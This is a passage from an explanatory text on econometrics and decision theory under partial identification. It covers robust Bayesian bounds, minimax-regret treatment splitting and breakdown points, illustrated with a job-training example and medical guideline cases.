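Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide proved the general result in 2012. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) explains that credible intervals for a partially identified quantity are too small by the usual standard for confidence intervals. Suppose a is really 0.95 and b is 0.05. The ATE is then 0.60, which lies outside the credible interval, and in large samples from this population the interval would miss the true effect every time. A Bayesian can reply that the 95% has a different meaning. If a and b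 were drawn evenly from all possible values in many populations, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This is correct, but useful only to someone who believes the prior.

Uniform priors look like a neutral choice, but there are several ways to be neutral. An analyst could instead spread the probability evenly over the ATE. Saporta (2026), in *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes*, uses a third approach, which spreads it evenly over the possible shares of each response type. (In the training example without the invitation, there are eight types, because a person does or does not take part and has one of four patterns of job outcomes.)

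| What the analyst treats as equally likely | 95% credible interval for the ATE | Probability that the course helps |
|---|---|---|
| All values of a and b, independently | −0.238 to 0.538 | 0.755 |
| All values of the ATE in the identified set | −0.325 to 0.625 | 0.650 |
| All possible shares of the eight response types | −0.141 to 0.441 | 0.829 |

The assumption that a and b are independent also matters a great deal. If the analyst keeps the uniform prior for each but believes that the two are always equal, the ATE is exactly 0.15, as if it were point identified. If the analyst believes that they always add to 1, the ATE is equally likely to be anywhere in the identified set, as in the second row of the table. A negative relation is plausible when the participants are the keener half of the population, since b is then high and a is low.

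Zheng and colleagues found a less obvious case in a model where the bias from hidden confounders depends on the direction in which the confounders push the outcome. The data do not reveal this direction. Zheng and colleagues prove that if an analyst treats all directions as equally likely, the bias concentrates near zero as the number of confounders grows. With 10 confounders, its standard deviation is about a third of the largest possible bias, and with 100 it is a tenth. An analyst who made this choice to be neutral would in effect have assumed that there is hardly any confounding. They recommend assuming the direction that gives the largest bias unless there is real information about the direction.

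### Reporting the answer for every prior

Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa published a method in 2021 that splits a prior into two parts. The first covers quantities the analyst can learn from the data, such as the participants' job rate, and the analyst chooses a single prior for it. The second covers a and b given those quantities, and the method uses every possible prior for it. Since all of these priors fit the data equally well, the analyst reports the whole collection of posteriors. Statisticians call this a *robust Bayesian* analysis.

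Three summaries describe the collection of posteriors. The range of posterior means runs from the average lower bound to the average upper bound. The *robust credible interval* is the shortest interval that has at least 95% probability under every posterior, as *Identification and Inference Under Narrative Restrictions* (2021) explains. The analyst can also report the lowest and highest probability of any claim across the posteriors.

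With 1,000 people and no assumptions, the posterior means in the training example run from −0.35 to 0.65. The robust credible interval runs from −0.380 to 0.680, which is also the 95% confidence interval for the whole identified set. *SVARs with breaks* (2024) confirms that the two kinds of interval generally agree in large samples. Depending on the prior, the probability that the course helps could be anything from 0 to 1, so the 0.755 came entirely from the uniform priors. If the organisers also use the random invitation, that probability is between 0.90 and 1 under every prior. The remaining doubt is due to sampling error, because the lower bound is estimated at 0.04 and its true value might be below zero.

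Economists have applied the method to models of how shocks, such as a sudden fall in oil production, spread through an economy. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) reports that in some of these studies, much of the apparent information in the ordinary Bayesian results came from the part of the prior that data cannot revise.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) reaches a similar result more directly. It puts a posterior only on quantities that can be learned from the data and calculates the identified set from them, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a prior inside the set. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses this approach to compare policies by their worst expected results.

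But using every prior also admits absurd ones, including one that is certain that a is 0 and b is 1. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) defends the ordinary Bayesian approach because it can use real prior information about the quantity of interest. A compromise is to vary the prior only within limits. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* starts from a benchmark prior and changes only the part that the data cannot revise, so a prior that fits the data badly can never determine the result. For a simple version, suppose the organisers of the training course give the uniform priors a weight of 90% and let the other 10% be anything. The probability that the course helps is then between 0.68 and 0.78, though the organisers would still have to defend the choice of 90%.

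### When a prior is better than a range

*Stress-Testing Assumptions* (Oganisian, 2026) is a practical guide to Bayesian sensitivity analysis. Bayesians treat all unknown quantities alike, so an untestable assumption is a belief about one more unknown. Instead of assuming there is no hidden confounding, the analyst specifies a distribution for its direction and size, and the posterior then includes this uncertainty. Oganisian provides code for hidden confounding, wrongly recorded treatments, and outcomes missing for reasons related to their values. Few researchers use these methods, which Oganisian attributes to a lack of accessible instructions.

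Such a distribution is more useful than a range if there is evidence about how often departures of different sizes occur. Suppose that 40 other towns had offered the course and also run randomised trials in which everyone complied. In those towns, the raw difference between participants and others overstated the effect by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the organisers' town resembles the others, the effect is about 0.20, the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.28, and the probability that the gain exceeds 15 points is 0.89. A range based on the largest past overstatement, like the limits in the gun law study, would not reflect that most overstatements were much smaller.

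Saporta's further reasons for preferring credible intervals to bounds are that bounds handle one outcome at a time and cannot express degrees of confidence, whereas a posterior can describe several outcomes together and give an interval for any level. Both advantages depend on the prior. In one of Saporta's tests, the 95% credible interval of 0.81 to 1.20 contained the true value of 1.00, but a single success cannot show how often such intervals miss. In another, the posterior was concentrated around the true effect of 0.55, but that effect was point identified, so the data alone would have been enough to locate it. Saporta describes a prior spread evenly over response types as truly uninformative, yet in the training example it gives a narrower interval than either of the other neutral priors.

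It is better to report a range if the analyst has no such record, or if the readers disagree about the prior. Manski developed his approach to policy for officials who find no probability distribution credible. If the organisers find the three neutral priors equally acceptable, they have no reason to prefer a probability of 0.83 to one of 0.65, and should report the range.

They can also report both, and Zheng and colleagues advise analysts to compare their posteriors with the bounds. With the trials in 40 towns, they would report 0.12 to 0.28 for readers who accept that the towns are alike, and 0.04 to 0.44 for readers who accept only that the invitation was random. If this town's job centre had filled the course with people who had been out of work for years, the first range would be wrong but the second would still hold.

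## Choose an action when the effect is an interval

The organisers of the training course have to decide whether next year's population, which resembles this year's, should take it. They need to know the *break-even effect*, the rise in the job rate at which the course's benefits equal its cost. If training one person costs $2,000 and a new job is worth $10,000, the break-even effect is 0.20, because one extra job for every five people trained covers the cost of training them.

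If the whole interval for the ATE lies above the break-even effect, training everyone is the best choice. If it all lies below, the organisers should cancel the course. Even a wide interval can settle the decision. The random invitation alone gives 0.04 to 0.44, which is enough when the break-even effect is 0.03 or 0.50. Monotone response and monotone selection shrink the interval to 0.18 to 0.30, but if the break-even effect is 0.20, the organisers still could not decide. An analyst can stop adding assumptions once the interval lies on one side of the break-even effect, because a further assumption could be wrong and would not change the decision.

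When the interval contains the break-even effect, the organisers face *ambiguity*, because some values in the interval favour the course and others favour cancelling it. Manski took the word from Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote about uncertainty that people may be unable to express as probabilities. The next calculations leave out costs, so the break-even effect is zero. They also leave out the invitation, so the interval without assumptions is −0.35 to 0.65.

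### Expected welfare, maximin and minimax regret

Decision theorists describe such a choice with a list of actions, a list of possible *states* of the world, and the *welfare* each action would produce in each state. Here a state is a pair of values for a and b, the two unobserved job rates, and welfare is the share of the population with a job. That share is 0.35 + 0.5a if everyone takes the course and 0.20 + 0.5b if no one does. Each action is better in some states, so the organisers need a criterion for weighing the states.

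*Expected welfare* requires a probability for each state, and the organisers then choose the action with the highest average. With the uniform priors used earlier, a and b both average 0.5, so the expected job rate is 0.60 with the course and 0.45 without it, and everyone should train. The criterion works well when there is evidence for the prior, such as the trials in 40 other towns. Without such evidence, the choice of prior determines the decision. For example, someone who expects a to be 0.3 and b to be 0.7 calculates that the course lowers the job rate by 0.05 and cancels it.

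Under *maximin*, the organisers choose the action whose worst result is least bad. The job rate could be as low as 0.35 if everyone trains and as low as 0.20 if no one does, so maximin also favours training everyone. It does so even though the course might lower the job rate by 35 percentage points. A drop that large could happen only if 70% of people would have jobs without the course, and maximin compares only the lowest job rate possible under each action.

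The recommendation reverses if the organisers know that 45% of people would have jobs without the course. The course could then lower the rate to 35% or raise it to 85%, and under maximin they should cancel it. When the outcome without the new treatment is certain, maximin rejects the treatment if it could do any harm, however large the possible gain. This suits a planner who must avoid a particular disaster, but few social programmes carry that kind of risk.

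The statistician Leonard Savage objected to the pessimism of maximin in 1951 and proposed *minimax regret*. The regret of an action in a state is how much less welfare it yields than the best action in that state. The planner chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. Manski prefers this criterion because an action with a small maximum regret yields, in every state, nearly as much welfare as the best action for that state.

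Adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the others is best under minimax regret. Suppose the organisers can run only one of several courses, and the gains depend on whether local employers value certificates.

| Course | Extra jobs per 100 people, employers value certificates | Extra jobs, employers do not | Largest regret, X and Y only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
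| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Z | 0 | 12 | – | 10 |

The organisers choose X when Z is unavailable and Y when Z is available. Theorists who want choices to be consistent across different menus regard this as a serious fault. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, say that they want to improve actual decisions and do not value consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. This position is reasonable for a planner with a fixed list of options, but less so for one who can add or drop options before choosing.

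### Why minimax regret splits the population

A planner who treats a whole population can also give the new treatment to only some people. Let A be the existing treatment, B the new one, and δ the share of people, chosen at random, who get B. Let M(B) be the largest possible gain per person from B, and M(A) the largest possible loss per person from B.

If B raises the average outcome by an amount τ, the best choice is to give it to everyone. The planner who gave it to a share δ has a regret of τ(1 − δ), which is at most M(B)(1 − δ). If B lowers the average outcome, the best choice is to give it to nobody, and the regret is at most M(A)δ. Raising δ makes the first of these limits smaller and the second larger. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal:

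$$
M(B)\,(1-\delta) = M(A)\,\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta = \frac{M(B)}{M(A)+M(B)},
\qquad \text{largest regret} = \frac{M(A)\,M(B)}{M(A)+M(B)} .
$$

In the training example with no assumptions, M(B) is 0.65 and M(A) is 0.35, so the organisers would train 65% of the population. The split changes if they limit Tan's Λ, which caps how far hidden characteristics can shift the odds of taking the course.

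| Limit | ATE | Share to train | Largest regret | Largest regret if everyone trains | If no one trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.35 to 0.65 | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Λ = 3 | −0.133 to 0.533 | 80% | 0.107 | 0.133 | 0.533 |
| Λ = 2 | 0 to 0.475 | Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.475 |

A largest regret of 0.2275 means that at worst about 23 fewer people in every 100 will have jobs than under the best choice. Manski compares the split to an investor's diversified portfolio. Either treatment might be the worse one, and dividing the population between them guarantees that some people, but not everyone, will get it.

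The exact share depends on how the planner values outcomes. If welfare is the logarithm of the job rate, so that a given rise counts for more when few people have jobs, Manski's formula gives 60% in the case without assumptions. The planner still splits people between treatments under any welfare function that rises continuously with the average outcome, as long as the best treatment is unknown.

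A planner who cannot split the population, such as a doctor with one patient, should choose B if M(B) is larger than M(A). This happens exactly when the midpoint of the interval is above the break-even effect. A planner who maximizes expected welfare and treats every effect in the interval as equally likely would make the same choice.

### Acting on limits that are too tight

The calculation assumes the limit on hidden confounding is correct. The next table shows the largest regret when the organisers act on one limit but a different one is correct.

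| Limit the organisers act on | Share trained | Largest regret if no limit is right | If Λ = 3 is right | If Λ = 2 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0.228 | 0.187 | 0.166 |
| Λ = 3 | 80% | 0.280 | 0.107 | 0.095 |
| Λ = 2 | Everyone | 0.350 | 0.133 | 0 |

Organisers who act on Λ = 2 believe they risk nothing. If the right limit is 3, the course could leave 13 people in every 100 without a job they would otherwise have had, and if no limit is right, it could do so to 35. Manski warns that the smaller regret from stronger assumptions is illusory if those assumptions are false.

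Assuming too little can also lead to a bad choice. If Λ = 2 is right, the course cannot do harm, and organisers who insist on assuming nothing could deprive nearly 17 people in every 100 of a job. In this example, setting the limit too loose raises the largest regret more than setting it too tight does, because the possible gain from the course is larger than the possible loss. The reverse would be true of a treatment with small benefits and serious side effects.

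### Treating equals unequally

Manski reports that people readily accept diversification by investors and firms, but object when a planner proposes it for treating people. Their objection is that similar people deserve similar treatment regardless of the consequences, so showing that diversification limits regret does not answer it.

He replies that the planner treats equals equally before the random draw, when everyone has the same chance of each treatment. After the draw, the planner does not, because some people are in training and others just like them are not. Someone who thinks fairness concerns what people actually receive can still reject the split, but then has to accept the larger regret of giving everyone the same treatment, which is 0.35 rather than 0.2275 in the training example.

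Splitting also produces evidence. If the organisers train a random 65% of 1,000 people and everyone complies, the difference in job rates estimates the ATE with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.065. They can then recalculate the split for the next year's population. Manski calls this *adaptive diversification*. Each year's split minimises maximum regret given current knowledge, so this year's people sacrifice nothing for next year's, unlike in a trial designed only for learning. He suggests it for centralised health systems such as Britain's National Health Service, and he and Rachel Cassidy proposed it for testing and treating tuberculosis in poorer countries.

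Organisers who act on Λ = 2 and train everyone lose this opportunity. With no untrained group left for comparison, they could not tell from the following year's records if the limit was too tight.

### When the bounds come from a sample

The split so far assumes the planner knows the exact identified set, but a planner usually has only an estimate. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey, traces the standard treatment of this problem to a 2012 article by Stoye. A trial estimates the effect in one population, and the planner must decide for another, where the effect may differ somewhat. The planner chooses a rule that turns every possible estimate into a decision, and judges the rule by its average regret over repeated samples.

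Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, give the solution for a simple version. The estimate μ̂ has a standard error σ, and the true effect for the planner's population is within k of the effect that the trial measures. If k is at most 1.25σ, the best rule is to treat everyone when the estimate is positive and no one when it is negative. For a larger k, the planner treats the share

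$$
\delta = \frac{\hat\mu + k^*}{2k^*} \quad \text{when } -k^* \le \hat\mu \le k^*, \qquad\text{where } \frac{k^*}{2k} = \frac12 - \Phi\!\left(-\frac{k^*}{\sigma}\right),
$$

and everyone or no one when the estimate is outside that range. Φ is the normal distribution function, and k\* is always smaller than k.

In the training example, the interval without assumptions is 0.15 ± 0.5, so k is 0.5. With 1,000 people, σ is only 0.015, so k\* is practically equal to k and the rule gives (0.15 + 0.5)/1 = 0.65, as before. Sampling error matters more when it is about as large as k. Suppose a small trial in another town estimates an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.06.

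| How far the towns may differ (k) | Estimated bounds | Share to train | Share if the planner ignores sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.12 | Everyone | 86% |
| 0.09 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 89% | 78% |
| 0.12 | −0.07 to 0.17 | 72% | 71% |

In the top row, the planner acts as if the two towns were identical, even though the estimated bounds include zero. A noisy estimate already spreads the risk, because chance makes it positive in some samples and negative in others, so randomly choosing whom to train would add nothing. Oddly, a more precise trial can therefore lead the planner to train fewer people. With the same estimate of 0.05 but a standard error of 0.01, the rule would train 86% of people instead of everyone.

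This result depends on judging a rule by how it would perform over many samples. Bayesians object that a planner who has already seen the data should not care what the rule would have done with other data. The objection has force here because the people of this town face one decision based on one estimate, and spreading risk across imagined samples does not protect them.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) shows that the standard criteria give limited guidance when the effect is partially identified. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule is at least as good in every state and better in some. This requirement excludes many bad rules when the effect is point identified, but it excludes no rules when the effect is partially identified. Even a rule that adopts a policy only when the estimates look terrible is then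 admissible, because some patterns of data are compatible with both a helpful and a harmful policy. A competing rule that adopted the policy more often for those patterns would do better if the policy helps but worse if it harms, so it would not be at least as good in every state.

Maximin is too restrictive because, in the setting Montiel Olea and colleagues study, it keeps the status quo regardless of the data. Minimax regret uses the data, but if the bounds are wide enough, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest maximum regret, and they can recommend different policies for the same estimate. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest the rule that splits the population least often, because many policies are hard to randomise. In the simple case, this rule is the formula above.

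Their rule also gives a different kind of breakdown point, the largest amount of hidden confounding at which the planner should still adopt the better-looking policy for everyone. In the small-trial example, the sign of the effect becomes uncertain once k exceeds 0.05, but the planner should still train everyone until k reaches about 0.084. Reporting only the point where the sign becomes uncertain may therefore make a sound decision look fragile.

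Qiu and Stoye apply the formula to a Colombian programme that subsidised university study for students who passed cut-offs for both ability and family wealth. They ask whether the government should have raised the ability cut-off. Each subsidy costs $12,234, and each student who attends university because of it brings a benefit of $59,744, so the benefits exceed the cost if the subsidy raises attendance by more than 20.5 percentage points. At the existing cut-offs it raises attendance by about 31 percentage points. The effect may be different for the students who would lose their subsidy, because they score above the existing ability cut-off, so Qiu and Stoye limit how much the effect can change with each point of the ability score.

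| Largest change in the effect per point of ability | Cut-off raised by 8 points | By 32 points | By 38 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 percentage point | 0 | 6% | 11% |
| 1.5 percentage points | 0 | 21% | 24% |

Each figure is the probability with which the planner should raise the cut-off. In most cases, the planner should leave it alone. With a limit of 1 percentage point and a rise of 38 points, the effect on the students concerned could be anywhere from about 17 to 45 points. That range includes the break-even effect, so the planner should hedge a little. Qiu and Stoye concede that their choice of limits is ad hoc, but even the smallest limit is larger than their rough guess from the data, which supports leaving the cut-off where it is.

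### Doses that no trial has tested

Drug trials often compare a single dose with a placebo, and for cancer drugs this is often the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Half the dose might be better, but a firm has little reason to test it, because dividing the same number of patients among more doses leaves fewer patients per dose and makes approval harder to obtain. Manski therefore asks what a two-arm trial implies about the untested dose if a higher dose never worsens a patient's disease and never removes a side effect.

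Suppose that 50% of patients remain ill on the placebo and 20% on the full dose, and that 40% have a serious side effect on the full dose and none on the placebo. A patient who recovers without a side effect has a welfare of 1. Remaining ill lowers welfare by 1 and a side effect lowers it by 0.5, so average welfare is 0.50 on the placebo and 0.60 on the full dose. At worst, the half dose cures no more patients than the placebo and causes side effects as often as the full dose, and average welfare is 0.30. At best, it cures as many patients as the full dose and causes no side effects, and average welfare is 0.80.

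The placebo can be ruled out because the full dose is certainly better on average. The half dose could be better than the full dose by as much as 0.20 or worse by as much as 0.30, so a health service using minimax regret would give the half dose to 0.20/0.50 = 40% of patients and the full dose to the other 60%. Its largest regret would be 0.12, compared with 0.20 if everyone got the full dose. With these numbers, a doctor with a single patient would prescribe the full dose, but Manski finds that in some cases the doctor should choose a dose the trial did not include.

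Manski considers the two direction assumptions credible for most drugs, though they can fail if the disease and the side effects interact. A health service that followed this advice would give an untested dose to two patients in five. Because it would choose those patients at random, it would soon learn how the half dose compares with the full dose.

### Guidelines based on the better-measured half of the evidence

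Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, makes a stroke about five times as likely. Blood thinners such as warfarin prevent strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeding. Since 2006, doctors have had a guideline based on the CHADS2 score, which adds up points for risk factors such as old age, diabetes and an earlier stroke. The guideline includes no explicit advice on how to weigh the risk of bleeding.

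Many doctors who know the score don't follow it. In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and Chan estimated that stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes, and found that measurable differences in how much patients benefit did not justify most departures from the guideline. The same group reached a far less favourable view in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025), after asking how much harm the treatment might do to different patients. A working paper by Abaluck, Agha and Chan (2026) followed under the same main title.

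They used eight randomised trials to predict the benefit of treatment for each of about 112,000 patients in the American veterans' health system. Treatment lowers these patients' risk of stroke by 4.1 percentage points on average, and the benefit varies between patients. The trials cannot show how the harm, bleeding, varies. The trials included about 4,700 patients, whose bleeding risk without treatment was 2.7%, compared with 5.0% for the veterans. In a comparison across trials, each extra percentage point of bleeding risk without treatment was associated with 0.3 more percentage points of bleeding caused by the treatment, with a standard error of 0.4. The harm might therefore not vary with a patient's bleeding risk at all, or it might rise steeply with it.

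Patients who stand to gain most from treatment are also more likely to bleed (the correlation is about 0.4). Abaluck and colleagues considered one scenario in which the harm from treatment is unrelated to the benefit, and another in which the harm is proportional to the patient's bleeding risk without treatment. They compared rules by how many bleeds each would cause while preventing a given number of strokes. In the second scenario, following the CHADS2 score can be worse than treating the same number of patients at random, because the score selects the people whom treatment would harm most. The best rule for one scenario was only slightly better than random treatment, or worse, when the other scenario was true.

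The rule with the best worst-case result across the two scenarios ranks patients so that those treated have the same average bleeding risk as all patients. The treatment then causes the same number of bleeds in either scenario, so the planner no longer needs to know which is true. More than 90% of doctors do better than the score when judged by worst-case results, but none do if harm is unrelated to benefit.

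The study covers only two scenarios, far fewer than an identified set would contain. The harm could also rise faster than the bleeding risk, or depend on something nobody recorded, and a rule that is safe in both scenarios might then do badly. The study still shows how a guideline based on a well-measured benefit can be wrong when nobody knows how the harm is distributed. Before relying on either estimate of doctors' performance, a health service would want a trial that included patients at high risk of bleeding.

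### Deciding which states are possible

All of these criteria need a list of possible states. Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that intelligent decision-making is largely drawing up a realistic list, and they doubt that AI systems built on current machine learning will do this better than people. In one of their examples, a May 2024 election poll, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of those approached responded. Without assumptions, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%, and more computing power cannot narrow that range without other kinds of data or assumptions about the people who did not respond. Dominitz and Manski report that machine learning researchers usually fill such gaps by assuming that missing values resemble recorded ones. They found none who used weaker assumptions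 and reported a range, but they missed some work, including the method of Kilbertus and colleagues and the networks that output bounds. Human analysts face the same gap, and an AI system could also look for different data, for example by finding out how a job centre chose its trainees. Dominitz and Manski accept that a future form of AI might find an approach that people cannot now imagine.

Drawing up the list is hard partly because each state must be either included or left out. In their November 2026 paper, Dominitz and Manski propose giving each state a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, the degrees need not add up to 1, so a planner can raise one without lowering the others. The planner multiplies the regret in each state by its degree and chooses the action that minimises the largest result. In the training example, suppose the organisers give full membership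 to effects that are possible with Λ = 2, a degree of 0.5 to those that require Λ up to 3, and 0.2 to the rest. The largest weighted gain is 0.475 and the largest weighted loss is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07, so they would train 0.475/0.545 = 87% of people, compared with 65% without a limit and 100% with Λ = 2. The method can also include a state that nobody has thought of, if the planner can bound welfare in it. Its weakness is that the organisers have no obvious way to choose 0.5 rather than 0.3, and the largest weighted loss still comes from the most extreme state. Dominitz and Manski leave open whether real decision makers will find the idea useful, and plan to ask them for their degrees of membership.

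### How to report the result

The series of ranges that Manski recommends is more useful when each range is listed with the decision it supports. Tamer has suggested building the series in the opposite direction, starting with a model that gives a single number and relaxing its most worrying assumptions. The table adds the minimax-regret decisions for the training course, with and without counting its cost.

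| Assumptions | ATE | Share to train, ignoring costs | Share to train, break-even effect 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.35 to 0.65 | 65% | 45% |
| Valid invitation | 0.04 to 0.44 | Everyone | 60% |
| The same, with monotone response | 0.18 to 0.44 | Everyone | 92% |
| The same, with monotone selection as well | 0.18 to 0.30 | Everyone | 83% |
| Exogenous selection in place of monotone selection | 0.30 | Everyone | Everyone |

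If the course were free, the other assumptions would not change the decision for readers who accept the invitation as valid. But at a break-even effect of 0.20, adding monotone selection lowers the recommended share from 92% to 83%, because it excludes the largest possible gains and leaves the possible loss of 0.02 unchanged. A planner who wants to train everyone has to defend exogenous selection or a similarly strong assumption.

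The breakdown point for the decision at hand belongs next to the table. Without the invitation, the conclusion that the course helps at all holds until Λ reaches 2, but the conclusion that its effect exceeds the break-even value of 0.20 fails at a Λ of about 1.3. Reporting only the first figure would make the case for funding the course look stronger than it is. Sampling error belongs there too. With 1,000 people, the confidence interval for a valid invitation narrowly includes zero, so even the second row leaves a little doubt about whether the course helps.

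Manski argues that scientists who want the public to trust what they say they know should be honest about what they don't know. If a client wants one number, the analyst can still make a single recommendation, such as training 60% of people, and report the interval, the break-even effect and the criterion used to reach it. A client who disagrees can then see whether the disagreement is about the evidence, the value of a job or the attitude to risk.
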